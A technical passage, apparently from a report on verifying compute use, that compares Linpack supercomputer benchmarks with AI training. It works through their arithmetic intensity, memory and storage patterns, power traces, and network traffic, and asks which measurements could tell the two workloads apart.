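*Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) adapts the method from integers to FP8, because some newer NVIDIA chips have slower 8-bit integer units than their predecessors. An HPL run using this version would do most of its arithmetic on the same units as FP8 training, so counting the use of units or formats would not distinguish them. It is unclear whether TOP500 would accept such a run. Its clause on emulation covers only integer arithmetic, but the same rules require about (2/3)N³ double-precision operations, which an FP8 program doesn't perform.

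### Operations per byte

Two workloads that use the same arithmetic units may still differ in how they move data between those units and memory. Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its 16-bit units busy. Memory bandwidth, rather than the arithmetic units, limits the speed of workloads below that figure.

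For the trailing update, the intensity follows from the block size. Suppose n rows and columns remain and each number takes s bytes. The chip reads the trailing matrix, subtracts the product and writes the result back. The two narrow blocks that it multiplies are so small by comparison that we can leave them out:

```
operations   =  2 x n^2 x NB
bytes moved  =  2 x n^2 x s
intensity    =  NB / s
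```

Aurora's HPL-MxP run used blocks of 1,536 columns and 2-byte numbers, which gives 768 operations per byte. Its HPL run used blocks of 384 columns and 8-byte numbers, which gives 48. The size of the remaining matrix cancels out of this ratio, so panel steps get shorter throughout the run, but their intensity stays the same until the matrix is almost gone. In Aurora's HPL-MxP run, intensity would fall by a tenth only in about the last 4% of the panel steps.

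Dell Technologies' *High Performance LINPACK for Accelerator Introspection* gives the settings for a run on eight AMD MI300X accelerators, with 614,400 rows and a block size of 2,560. With 2-byte numbers, the intensity would be 1,280, but the matrix would take up only half of the accelerators' memory. With 4-byte numbers, it would nearly fill the memory. AMD's version therefore probably stores the matrix as 4-byte numbers and converts only the inputs to each multiplication, in which case the intensity is about 640.

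For a training multiplication, the chip has to read two matrices and write a third. If all three have 4,096 rows and columns of 2-byte numbers, this comes to 1,365 operations per byte. Larger layers give higher values:

| Operation | Format | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HPL trailing update, blocks of 384 | FP64 | 48 |
| HPL-MxP trailing update, blocks of 1,536 | BF16 | 768 |
| Training, matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 | BF16 | 1,365 |
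| Training, 8,192 tokens through a layer with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs | BF16 | 3,584 |
| Optimizer update | mostly FP32 | less than 1 |

HPL-MxP and the two training multiplications all do well over 295 operations per byte, so the arithmetic units limit the speed of each. They also limit HPL, at 48 operations per byte, because the H100 is much slower in FP64. It does 67 trillion FP64 operations a second and needs only 20 operations per byte to keep its 64-bit tensor cores busy. At top speed and with Aurora's block sizes, an H100 would move about 1.4 trillion bytes a second in HPL and 1.3 trillion in HPL-MxP, both around 40% of what its memory can deliver. A monitor that records only memory traffic would therefore have trouble telling the two benchmarks apart, even though HPL-MxP does sixteen times as many operations per byte.

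By the same calculation, the training multiplications in the table would need 8% to 22% of the memory's capacity. A whole training step needs more, because it also includes operations that do little arithmetic on a lot of data, such as normalization and the optimizer update. The step's average could easily reach Linpack's level, depending on the model and how well the developers have tuned the program.

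Rahman and Tajdari tested whether intensity alone can identify training. On one type of H100, they measured 286 configurations that did no training and compared them with a range from reference training runs. Of these, 101, or 35%, fell inside the range. Image-recognition networks fell inside it when they processed many pictures at once. Language models did so while reading a prompt, which takes large multiplications much like those of a forward pass. When the same models generated text one token at a time, they had to fetch all their weights to do very little arithmetic, so memory limited their speed.

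All 286 configurations ran a neural network, either for inference or for a forward pass without the rest of the training step. The test therefore shows that a fixed range of intensities cannot identify training, but not whether Linpack falls within that range. The 35% also doesn't estimate a false-positive rate, because Rahman and Tajdari chose difficult cases.

Linpack's intensities of 768 and 48 can't be compared directly with the range from the reference runs, because those runs used FP32. The same multiplication has half the intensity with 4-byte numbers that it has with 2-byte ones. The 4,096-wide multiplication in the table would drop from 1,365 to 683, slightly below HPL-MxP on Aurora. So a range wide enough for both FP32 and BF16 training would probably include many HPL-MxP runs. Whether it would include native HPL depends more on the block size, which the operator chooses.

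Changes in intensity over time are more informative. Training alternates between multiplications with an intensity in the thousands and an optimizer update with an intensity below one. But the update can be very short. It moves roughly 28 bytes for each weight, counting the gradient, the optimizer's running averages and the new weight. A chip updating one billion weights would finish in about 8 milliseconds at the H100's full memory speed. A counter that gives one reading a second would average the update with the rest of the step.

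### How each workload fills memory

On Aurora, the HPL-MxP matrix occupied about 701 gigabytes per node, or 91% of the 768 gigabytes on the node's six accelerators, and the HPL matrix occupied about 717 gigabytes. In both cases the program reserves the space once and then overwrites the matrix with its factors, L and U. It cannot release the finished part, because it needs the factors to compute the solution. Memory use therefore stays constant from shortly after the start of a Linpack run until the end.

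While measured memory use stays flat during a Linpack run, the part of the matrix that the program still updates, called the trailing matrix, shrinks. If Aurora had run at constant speed, the trailing matrix would have covered about 442 gigabytes per node halfway through the HPL-MxP run, 278 after three quarters of the time and 175 after seven eighths. This shrinkage would be a very clear sign of Linpack, but the usual counters miss it because they measure how much memory a program has reserved and how busy the memory is, and neither depends on which part the program is using.

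In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, the full memory of fourteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The forward pass also stores activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the backward pass uses and then discards. Memory use therefore rises and falls once per training step.

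The counter often doesn't show this rhythm, which might otherwise give training away. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, keeps memory reserved after a program has finished with it so that the next step can reuse it, because reserving memory is slow. Seen from outside, memory use therefore climbs during the first few steps and then levels off, as it does in a Linpack run.

The start of the job is the remaining place to look for a difference. The features in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier include the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds and the time until memory use levels off. HPL reserves memory for its matrix all at once, while a PyTorch program's memory use grows as it loads the model and processes the first batch of data. This difference depends on the software, since JAX, another training framework, reserves three quarters of the chip's memory at the start by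 default. Detecting it also requires monitoring from the start of the job.

Traffic between the accelerator and its host computer varies just as much, and it can be light or heavy in both HPL and training. NVIDIA's HPL normally keeps the whole matrix on the accelerators, but an optional out-of-core mode for larger problems puts the excess in the host's memory and moves it back and forth during the run. NVIDIA recommends using 6 to 16 gibibytes of host memory for the matrix on ordinary servers (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes) and 50 to 90 on systems whose processors have a faster link to the accelerator. The versions of HPL on Aurora and Frontier exchange panels with the host in any case. Training usually needs little from the host beyond new data, but developers who are short of accelerator memory sometimes keep the optimizer state on the host and move it in every step.

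### Training data and checkpoints

Linpack and AI training differ more clearly in their use of storage. Linpack reads a short file of settings, generates its matrix from a random-number formula, and prints a few lines with the running time and the accuracy check. It saves neither the matrix nor the solution. If a node fails in the third hour, the operator normally has to restart the run from the beginning.

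Training reads data from storage, but the amount is small for text. Fifteen trillion tokens at 4 bytes each take up 60 terabytes. Spread over 60 days, this is about 12 megabytes a second for the entire cluster, which could easily go unnoticed among other traffic. Images and video need far more.

Checkpoints are easier to see. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state, from which developers can resume training after a failure. A run on thousands of chips will almost certainly have failures, and without checkpoints each one would erase all the work done so far. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint would be 840 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight model and 4.8 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

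The on-chip counters may barely register checkpoint writes. If 1,000 accelerators share the smaller checkpoint, each sends less than a gigabyte to its host, which takes a fraction of a second. The storage system receives the whole checkpoint as a burst of nearly a terabyte, and more bursts follow at fairly regular intervals. A verifier would therefore need the storage logs, or a record of the traffic to the storage servers, and would have to trust them.

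Large writes are strong evidence against Linpack but do not prove training, because long scientific simulations also save their state. An absence of writes is evidence against training if the observation window is long enough. Few developers would run thousands of accelerators for four hours without saving anything, whereas a Linpack run of that length normally writes almost nothing. Over ten minutes, a training run between two checkpoints could also write almost nothing.

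## Power draw

Power is easier to observe from outside than memory or storage. A verifier can measure it at the building's supply, at a rack, at a node or on the cable that feeds one chip. But the average level reveals little about the workload. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the draw of a node with eight H100s, recorded once a minute. The median was 7.92 kilowatts while the node trained a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and 7.97 kilowatts during gpu-burn, a stress test that multiplies matrices continuously. These figures differ by less than 1%, so an observer has to look at how power changes over time.

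### A Linpack run at the facility meter

An HPL run on a whole supercomputer should leave a simple trace at the facility meter. Power rises steeply as thousands of accelerators start within seconds of one another, then stays level for most of the run. It declines once the accelerators have to wait for data and drops to idle when the program ends.

Running HPL greatly increases an accelerator's power draw because idle accelerators draw so little. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 73 watts for an idle H100 and a peak of 696 watts for one running HPL.

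LineShine, which tops the TOP500 list, draws about 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while the chips compute. Other Linpack runs draw far less power. The French machine KAIROS leads the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency. Its speed and efficiency imply a draw of about 42 kilowatts, a thousandth of LineShine's.

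We can estimate the shape of the decline from the model that Goto and colleagues use for Aurora. Late in the run, communication sets the pace, and the share of each panel step that an accelerator spends on GEMM falls in proportion to the width of the trailing matrix. Suppose that an H100 draws 695 watts during GEMM and only its idle power while it waits:

| Share of the declining phase still to come | Time spent on GEMM | Average draw |
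|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 695 W |
| 50% | 71% | about 510 W |
| 25% | 50% | about 380 W |
| 4% | 20% | about 200 W |

Power falls slowly at first and then faster. The real decline is probably shallower, because a chip waiting for data usually keeps its clocks running and draws more power than an idle one. In the single-node test by Chalmers and colleagues, the accelerators began to wait after half the panel steps, with about a quarter of the running time left. A quarter of a 4.4-hour run like Aurora's would be a little over an hour.

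HPL-MxP may show one more stage, because power should settle briefly at a lower level during the refinement phase at the end.

### How the lists measure power

The TOP500 and Green500 report power as an average over the timed part of a run, so the figure does not show how power draw varied within that time. The Green500 divides the HPL score by this average.

Both lists use a method from the Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group, which defines three levels of measurement quality. At the lowest level, the operator takes at least one reading a second on part of the machine and scales the result up. At the highest level, meters continuously add up the energy use of the whole machine.

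An older version of the rules let operators measure power over as little as a fifth of the run. Their choice of that fifth could change the average by up to 20%, because they could pick a stretch near the end, when the accelerators were already idling. The group now requires an average over the whole timed part of the run. The size of the effect also shows that the late decline in power can be visible on a real machine.

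A run for the Green500 may draw power differently from a run for speed. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional wisdom for the Green500 was to pin the chip's clock at one frequency so that performance varies less. If the operator pins it low enough, the chip never reaches its power limit, and its power draw can follow the panel steps more closely.

### One node and one accelerator

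A power limit can make the power trace of a single chip look very flat. Every accelerator has a rated power, 700 watts for the H100, and an on-chip controller that lowers the clock speed when the work would push power above that rating. According to Jain and colleagues, firmware can make these corrections about once a millisecond, and additional hardware must handle shorter spikes. A chip rated at 700 watts may draw twice as much for up to 20 microseconds.

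Vercellino and colleagues ran HPL on one node with four H100s and solved two systems of equations in a row. The power trace shows two plateaus at about 695 watts per chip, or 99% of rated power. At that level, the draw depends on the chip's power limit as well as the workload, so any other program that pushes the chip to its limit would produce a plateau at the same height.

The two solves were much shorter than a run on a large machine. Four H100s have 320 gigabytes of memory, enough for a matrix with about 200,000 rows. At the measured speed of roughly 169 trillion operations a second, factoring a matrix that size takes about 32 seconds. With a block size of 1,024, the first panel step would last about half a second and the average step 0.16 seconds.

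Such steps could be hard to see even in a trace with ten readings a second. Aurora's first steps take 0.63 seconds each. If GEMM makes up 95% of the computing time, as in the test by Chalmers and colleagues, the other work in each step would take only about 30 milliseconds. Power might dip briefly during that work, but averaging over a tenth of a second would reduce the dip to a third of its depth. The standard NVML power reading on the H100 is averaged over a full second, no matter how often a program requests it, although a separate reading gives the instantaneous value.

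Later in the run, when the accelerator has to wait in every step, its power draw should alternate between its power limit and a much lower level. This alternation therefore becomes clearest when the steps are already short.

The rhythm of power dips may be fainter at the facility meter than on the chip. Each new panel travels along the rows of the grid, so processes receive it at slightly different times and their dips do not line up exactly. When a step lasts only 30 milliseconds, even small differences in timing could blur the rhythm in the total.

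### Training at the same scales

Training draws power less evenly. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint paper by Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large production run on racks of H100s. The chips draw close to their rated power while they compute, but their draw can fall almost to idle while they combine their gradients over the network. Most of the variation is at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts between a third of a second and five seconds.

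The same trace can also contain slower rhythms. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a trace based on the one from that production run. Its deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart, and the pattern between them repeated almost identically. In their example of a 50,000-GPU job, the facility's draw would fall from 35 megawatts to 7 during communication.

Power draw also has faster fluctuations, which *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes to stragglers (chips that finish later than the rest), collectives, and pipeline bubbles (gaps in which the chips that hold one part of the model wait for results from another part). *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) represents these fluctuations as a random signal around one dominant frequency. The signal is modeled rather than measured, but the choice of frequency draws on grid monitoring reports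 that link AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second.

Vercellino and colleagues measured the node-level power draw of two training workloads ten times a second. In the first, they fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, training the existing model further on new data. Power took about three minutes to rise because the software first had to load the model and divide it among the chips. It then fluctuated quickly, with longer pauses in between. The benchmark stops to evaluate the model every 48 training steps.

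Power draw varied more for the second workload, the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 16 nodes, it ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, or 0.75 to 3 kilowatts per node, compared with 0.42 kilowatts for an idle node. The widest swings came during evaluation, when the model generates test images in many small steps.

Neither workload stayed close to the node's rated power. The researchers also simulated a year at a 10-megawatt facility that ran only these two kinds of job, and its draw peaked at about 7.3 megawatts, although all the nodes were busy at times. A facility that stays near its rated power for hours would look more like HPL than like these jobs, but the Llama run by Latif and colleagues drew within 1% of the power of a stress test. Power draw depends heavily on how well developers have tuned the program.

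The optimizer update is also visible in the power draw of a single chip. Using a current probe on an H200, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a brief, deep dip at each update. Jain and colleagues found that spikes above rated power typically occur when a chip switches from light to heavy work, which happens after every pause in training. HPL makes this switch less often as long as look-ahead keeps the accelerator busy.

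Checkpoints and failures interrupt the cycle for longer. Jensen and colleagues describe drops in power every few minutes, often at unpredictable times, from checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalled collectives. After a failure, power stays low until the developers or their software reload the last checkpoint. Training then resumes with steps about as long as before, whereas an HPL run that fails has to start again with its longest step.

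### Fixed period or shrinking period

The main difference we predict is that any visible rhythm in the power trace will keep a nearly fixed period between interruptions during training, while in a Linpack run the period will get shorter until the run ends. A Linpack run with a constant period, or a training run whose period shrank steadily for hours, would count against this prediction.

Training's period isn't perfectly fixed, because stragglers and changes in the power limit make some steps longer than others. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs a site with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. When one of the site's switchboards or electrical panels approaches its capacity, Meta's software lowers the limits of all the accelerators behind it. The paper's simulations predict that a chip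 loses 5% of its training performance when its limit drops from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, so a training step would last about 5% longer. Training steps can get longer or shorter in this way, and they return to their old length when the limit returns to its old value, whereas Linpack's panel steps never return to their old length within the same run.

The prediction applies only to traces with a rhythm. Look-ahead can hide Linpack's steps for hours, and a developer can make training's power draw flatter by overlapping communication with computing. If the trace is flat, the observer has only the late decline and the interruptions to tell the two apart.

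### How often and how long to measure

To see a cycle, an observer needs more than two readings within it. For a cycle of half a second, this means more than four readings a second. Aurora's settings give the following minimum rates, again assuming constant speed:

| Share of the run elapsed | HPL, readings per second | HPL-MxP, readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.6 |
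| 75% | 8 | 5.7 |
| 87.5% | 13 | 9 |
| 99% | about 70 | about 50 |

In practice the rate should be several times higher, because a short dip can fall between two readings. Twenty to fifty readings a second would cover most of either run. A probe on the chip easily exceeds this rate, but many data center power meters do not.

Power readings taken once a second can show only cycles longer than two seconds. They could show the dips every 22 seconds in the trace that Jensen and colleagues used, but none of Aurora's panel steps, which last at most 0.88 seconds.

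Slow readings can also make the steps of a run seem to get longer when they are getting shorter. If an observer reads the instantaneous power once a second, Aurora's first HPL steps, which take 0.63 seconds, appear as a false cycle of about two and a half seconds. An hour later, the steps take only 0.53 seconds, but the false cycle has lengthened to about nine seconds.

Averaging prevents most of this by removing the rhythm. A one-second average leaves about a fifth of a smooth 0.63-second cycle and less than 5% of the 0.16-second cycle near the end of the run. At Meta's site, the power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues also found that these readings were consistently too high. This bias matters little for measuring a period, but the averaging makes the panel steps impossible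 to see.

The observation must also last long enough for the period to change. A good method is to count cycles and compare the total with what a fixed period would give. Let p be the length of the current panel step, R the time left in the run and W the length of the observation window, all in seconds. As long as W is short compared with R, the shrinking matrix adds roughly this many cycles:

```
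extra cycles  =  W^2 / (3 x p x R)
```

At the start of Aurora's HPL run, p is 0.63 and R is about 15,700. A one-minute window contains about 95 steps and gains 0.12 of a cycle, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A ten-minute window gains 12 cycles on top of about 955. When one eighth of the run time remains, a one-minute window gains almost four cycles.

Ten minutes would therefore usually be enough for a run like Aurora's, if the steps are visible at all. An unsure observer could repeat the measurement half an hour later. The five-second recordings by Gargiulo and Kulp would cover only about eight of Aurora's first steps, so they could show what happens within a step but not how step length changes. The formula assumes constant speed. Once communication limits the speed, the steps shorten more slowly relative to the time left, but they still shorten.

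### When operators smooth the power

Training may no longer show a rhythm in its power draw, because operators have started to smooth it. Power plants can need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, and repeated swings can cause damaging vibrations in generators. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a data center can change its draw and how strongly the draw can oscillate. Operators use three main methods to stay within such limits, and each leaves different evidence.

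The first is filler computation, which gives the chips other work while training pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a system called Firefly that checks each chip's activity about every millisecond and starts extra matrix multiplications when activity drops. Firefly slowed training by less than 5%, but monitoring the chips took up many processor cores.

Meta found that its monitoring was too slow to switch filler on and off in time, so it leaves the filler running throughout. The filler program constantly sends work to the tensor cores and measures how long its own instructions take. A slowdown indicates that training needs the same units, so the filler yields to it. Ardestani and colleagues report that the filler can draw nearly 800 watts per accelerator, slows training by less than 3% and completely removes the training pulses from a whole region's power trace.

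An observer at the facility meter would then see a plateau much like HPL's. Training would still differ over a longer period, because it wouldn't have HPL's gradual decline in the last hour or so. More evidence should remain on the chip, because Meta's filler works only with data in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest storage, and doesn't use the main memory. Memory activity should therefore still rise and fall with the training step, even while power and tensor-core use stay high.

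The second method limits power in the chip itself. On the GB200, the operator can set a minimum power draw and a maximum rate at which power can rise or fall. When the work stops, the chip keeps drawing the minimum for a set time and then ramps down gradually. Choukse and colleagues simulated these limits on their production trace, with the minimum at 90% of rated power, and found that they would increase energy use by 10.5%.

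This method makes the swings smaller but does not change their period. The minimum can't exceed 90% of rated power, and short peaks can still reach at least 110%, so the chip's power can vary by a fifth of its rating or more. A sensitive meter at the facility could still detect the rhythm. If an operator left a 90% minimum in place during a Linpack (HPL) run, power could also hardly decline toward the end, and the final drop would be gradual.

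The third method is to use batteries, which charge when the chips draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot. This smooths the supply without spending extra energy on useless work. Choukse and colleagues favour placing the batteries in the racks, where they also protect the equipment between the rack and the grid.

The battery system by Jensen and colleagues lets the power drawn from the grid follow the rack's power only gradually. In each moment, the grid draw moves toward the rack's draw at a rate proportional to the gap between them. Suppose it closes the gap at a rate of 10% a second, which takes it through 98% of a sudden change in about 40 seconds. The effect on a rhythm then depends strongly on its period:

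| Change in the rack's power | Share that remains on the grid side |
|---|---|
| Panel step of 0.63 seconds | 1% |
| Training cycle of one second | 1.6% |
| Training dips every 22 seconds | 33% |
| Decline over an hour | nearly all |

A facility meter would not show the panel steps or the one-second training cycle. It could still show the slower training dips and Linpack's late decline, but the abrupt end of a run would appear as a slope lasting about 40 seconds.

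On the chips' side of the battery, the accelerators still swing between high and low power, so a probe on a chip's supply cable records the same trace as it would without the battery. A verifier who can measure in only one place should therefore measure between the battery and the chips. If the operator has instead installed one large battery for the whole site, the rack meters are also between the battery and the chips, but they would need to take readings much faster than Meta's do.

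## Network traffic

Operators can smooth a data center's power draw, but this does not change the data its chips must exchange. How Linpack and AI training divide work among processors determines which processors exchange data, how much they send and how often.

### Rows and columns of processes

In HPL's grid, the processes in one row hold parts of the same matrix rows, and those in one column hold parts of the same matrix columns. Panel broadcasts therefore run along the grid's rows, while row swaps and the pivot search (the search for the largest number in a matrix column) run along the grid's columns.

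A process never needs to send data outside its own row and column. In Aurora's HPL run, on a 162 by 342 grid, each of the 55,404 processes had only 502 possible partners.

The messages differ greatly in size. Chalmers and colleagues describe each pivot search as an all-reduce, a collective in which every member of a group contributes data and receives the combined result. According to the HPL manual page *HPL_pdmxswp* on ManKier, these messages contain little more than two rows of the panel, or about 6 kilobytes for Aurora's 384-column panels. The program does one search for every column of the matrix, so the run included 28.8 million searches, or about 1,800 a second on average. At the start of the run, each panel broadcast delivered about 550 megabytes to each process.

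Chalmers and colleagues implement a row swap as two collectives. The first is a scatter, in which the processes that hold the top of the panel send a different set of rows to each of the other processes in their column. The second is an all-gather, in which every process in a column shares the rows it holds, so that all of them end up with the full set. Netlib's *HPL pdlaswp01T* estimates that a swap takes about as long as sending the new rows two to three times.

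The source of the broadcasts moves during the run because each successive panel belongs to the next column of the grid. With 125 columns, as in Aurora's HPL-MxP run, each column is the source once every 125 steps. At a constant computing speed, this interval is 110 seconds at the start and 27 seconds when one eighth of the time remains.

The data's route depends on the software. Netlib lists six broadcast methods for HPL, several of them rings, in which each process passes the panel to a neighbour. *Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks* (Lu, Matheson and colleagues, 2022) compares such methods on two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. Compared with the standard library's broadcast, rings made the mixed-precision benchmark 20% to 34% faster on Frontier but 2% to 12% slower on the older Summit. Operators of different machines may therefore choose different methods,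 and an observer could see different pairs of neighbours exchanging the same panels.

### HPL-MxP without pivoting

HPL-MxP doesn't need the pivot search or the row swaps, so it avoids their millions of small messages, but it still makes large transfers down the columns. In the version by Lu and colleagues, one process factors the square block at the top of the panel and sends it along its row and down its column. On Aurora, such a block would be about 9 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The processes in that column use the block to compute their pieces of L, and those in that row use it to compute their pieces of U. They then broadcast L along the rows and U down the columns.

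In the refinement phase at the end, each round in the version by Lu and colleagues needs one all-reduce over all processes to add up a column of N numbers. For a matrix the size of Aurora's, the column would be 462 megabytes in 64-bit numbers. This is the only part of the benchmark in which the whole machine adds up a large set of numbers, and it usually lasts only a few rounds.

### Volumes in Aurora's HPL-MxP run

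The following volumes are arithmetic based on the settings that Goto and colleagues published, not measurements. They assume that Aurora's version broadcasts L and U as Lu and colleagues describe. The first panel has 57,693,696 rows and 1,536 columns of 2-byte numbers:

```
whole panel                57,693,696 x 1,536 x 2 bytes  =  177 GB
per process, along a row   177 GB / 152                  =  1.17 GB
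per process, down a column 177 GB / 125                  =  1.42 GB
```

The panel of L is divided among the 152 rows of the grid, so each process receives about 1.2 gigabytes of it. The matching block of U is the same size but is divided among 125 columns. Each process therefore receives about 2.6 gigabytes in total in the first step.

The volume per step falls in proportion to the width of the trailing matrix. The duration of a step falls with the square of that width, as long as the machine keeps a constant speed. As a result, each step moves less data than the one before, but the traffic per second rises:

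| Share of the time elapsed | Step duration | Received along the row | Received down the column | Average per process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 s | 1.17 GB | 1.42 GB | 2.9 GB/s |
| 50% | 0.55 s | 0.93 GB | 1.13 GB | 3.7 GB/s |
| 75% | 0.35 s | 0.73 GB | 0.89 GB | 4.7 GB/s |
| 87.5% | 0.22 s | 0.58 GB | 0.71 GB | 5.9 GB/s |
| 99% | 0.04 s | 0.25 GB | 0.31 GB | about 14 GB/s |

The figure in the last row is too high for a real machine, because the accelerators have to wait for data by that point. Once the network limits the speed, the duration of a step falls only in proportion to the width, as the volume does, so the traffic per second levels off.

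Each process receives about 48 terabytes over the whole run. Lu and colleagues use a planning formula that gives twice that amount because it treats every panel as having its full initial length. A verifier checking a declared Linpack run against its network traffic would have to account for the matrix shrinking as the run proceeds.

These volumes are small for Aurora's network. Each node ran two processes and has eight network cards. If each card can receive 25 gigabytes a second, the usual speed for this type, the early traffic uses about 3% of the node's capacity. The software could send the broadcasts in short bursts with long gaps between them, or spread them over most of the step.

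### Row swaps on Aurora, panel factorization on Frontier

Timings by Goto and colleagues show that row swaps replaced GEMM as the longest phase late in Aurora's HPL run on 9,234 nodes. From then on, the network determined how fast the benchmark ran.

Goto and colleagues report that a different bottleneck, panel factorization and the waiting it involves, limited Frontier's speed at full scale. They cite *Insights from Optimizing HPL Performance on Exascale Systems* (2025), a performance analysis of HPL on Frontier, where the benchmark reached 1.35 exaflop/s.

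The wiring probably explains much of the difference. Frontier's network cards connect directly to the accelerators, so large blocks of rows can move from one accelerator's memory to another's without passing through the host. The pivot search, with its many small messages, is then the harder part to speed up. Aurora's cards connect to the ordinary processors, so rows have to pass through host memory. Servers built for AI training usually give each accelerator its own network card, so the end of a Linpack run on an AI cluster may look more like Frontier's.

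The two bottlenecks would produce different network traffic late in a run. On Aurora, an observer should see large transfers between processes in the same column. On a machine like Frontier, the links should carry less traffic, with many small exchanges in one column at a time.

Aurora's operators assigned row swaps to one network card on each processor and broadcasts to the other three, so that the large broadcasts would not delay the swaps. On a machine configured this way, anyone who can read each card's counters can tell swaps from broadcasts without looking at the messages.

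Developers can also change the traffic pattern for practical reasons. On Aurora, network faults sometimes delayed one process during a collective, which made a whole column of the grid wait, so the team replaced the first collective in each panel factorization with direct messages between pairs of processes. An observer looking for the standard sequence of collectives would not have found it.

### Collectives in transformer training

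Developers have five common ways of dividing a training run among accelerators, and large runs usually combine several of them.

| Method | What the developers divide | Who exchanges data | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The training data. Each copy of the model processes a different part | Accelerators that hold the same part of the model in different copies | Gradients, added up by an all-reduce once per step |
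| Sharded data parallelism | The training data, and also the weights, so that no accelerator stores the whole model | All members of the sharding group | Weights, collected by an all-gather before each layer runs, and gradients, added up and divided among the members |
| Tensor parallelism | Each weight matrix | Usually the accelerators within one node | Partial results, added up about four times per layer |
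| Pipeline parallelism | The layers, in successive stages | Accelerators in neighbouring stages | Results sent forward and errors sent back |
| Expert parallelism | The experts, alternative sub-networks within a layer | Potentially any two members of the group | Tokens sent to the experts chosen for them, and the experts' results sent back |

Suppose 1,024 H100s train a model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide. Each step processes 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens, using 16-bit numbers. The eight H100s in each node split every matrix, four nodes form a pipeline, and there are 32 copies of this pipeline. If each H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its top speed, a step takes a little over four seconds.

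Each accelerator holds one thirty-second of the model, with 4.4 gigabytes of gradients. In a ring all-reduce, the partial sums travel around the ring once and the finished sums travel around it again, so each accelerator sends nearly twice that amount:

```
gradients held     70 billion / 32 x 2 bytes   =  4.4 GB
sent per step      2 x (31/32) x 4.4 GB        =  8.5 GB
```

Pipeline parallelism adds up to about half a gigabyte. Tensor parallelism moves far more, roughly 300 gigabytes per accelerator in each step, but this traffic stays on the fast links inside the node, where an observer at a network switch would miss it.

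If the developers used sharded data parallelism alone, each accelerator would receive the 140 gigabytes of weights twice per step, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Each accelerator would then help sum 140 gigabytes of gradients. The eight chips in a node can share the data they receive, so only about 52 gigabytes per accelerator would have to cross the network each step.

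The volume per step stays the same throughout training. In the first arrangement, every step moves 8.5 gigabytes of gradient data per accelerator, because the number of weights doesn't change. With expert parallelism, the amount that any two accelerators exchange varies with the text, since different tokens go to different experts. The total stays roughly constant, because most such models send each token to a fixed number of experts.

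Average traffic is little help in identifying the workload. In the first training arrangement, each accelerator sends about 2 gigabytes a second over the network. Each process in Aurora's HPL-MxP run manages three accelerators, so its 2.9 gigabytes a second amount to about 1 gigabyte a second per accelerator. A different batch size or way of dividing the model could easily bring the training figure below the HPL-MxP figure.

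### Counters and packet capture

One of the three main ways an observer can collect network evidence is by reading link counters, which record how many bytes and packets pass through each connection. Network cards have these counters, and so do the links between NVIDIA accelerators in the same node. Reading them takes little overhead, but the operator usually controls the software that reads them.

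Counters on a network switch record the same totals at each port. A verifier could guard a switch more easily than thousands of servers. Port totals show how much data each node sends and receives but not which nodes exchange data. To identify those nodes, the switch has to keep flow records, which list source, destination and volume.

Packet capture copies the messages, or at least their headers, which contain the addresses and sizes. It is the most detailed method and by far the most demanding. A network card that receives 25 gigabytes a second would fill 1.5 terabytes of storage in a minute, so an observer would normally keep only headers or a small sample. The capture also has to take place at the link or the switch, because fast cluster networks write data directly into the receiving machine's memory and ordinary capture software on the host doesn't record it.

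The differences between Linpack and training call for different kinds of evidence:

| Difference | Linpack | Training | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume per step | Shrinks throughout the run | Constant | Link counters with several readings per step |
| Average traffic over minutes | Rises until the network limits the speed | Level between interruptions | Link or switch counters, even with slow readings |
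| Groups that communicate | Rows and columns of a grid, often dozens or hundreds of processes each | Often small groups within a node and larger ones between nodes | Flow records, plus link counters inside the nodes |
| Broadcasts or sums | Almost all the volume is copied data, except in refinement | Sums of gradients, often with gathered weights | Packet capture including contents |
| Direction | The source moves to the next column in every step | The same pattern repeats in every step | Flow records or packet headers with precise times |

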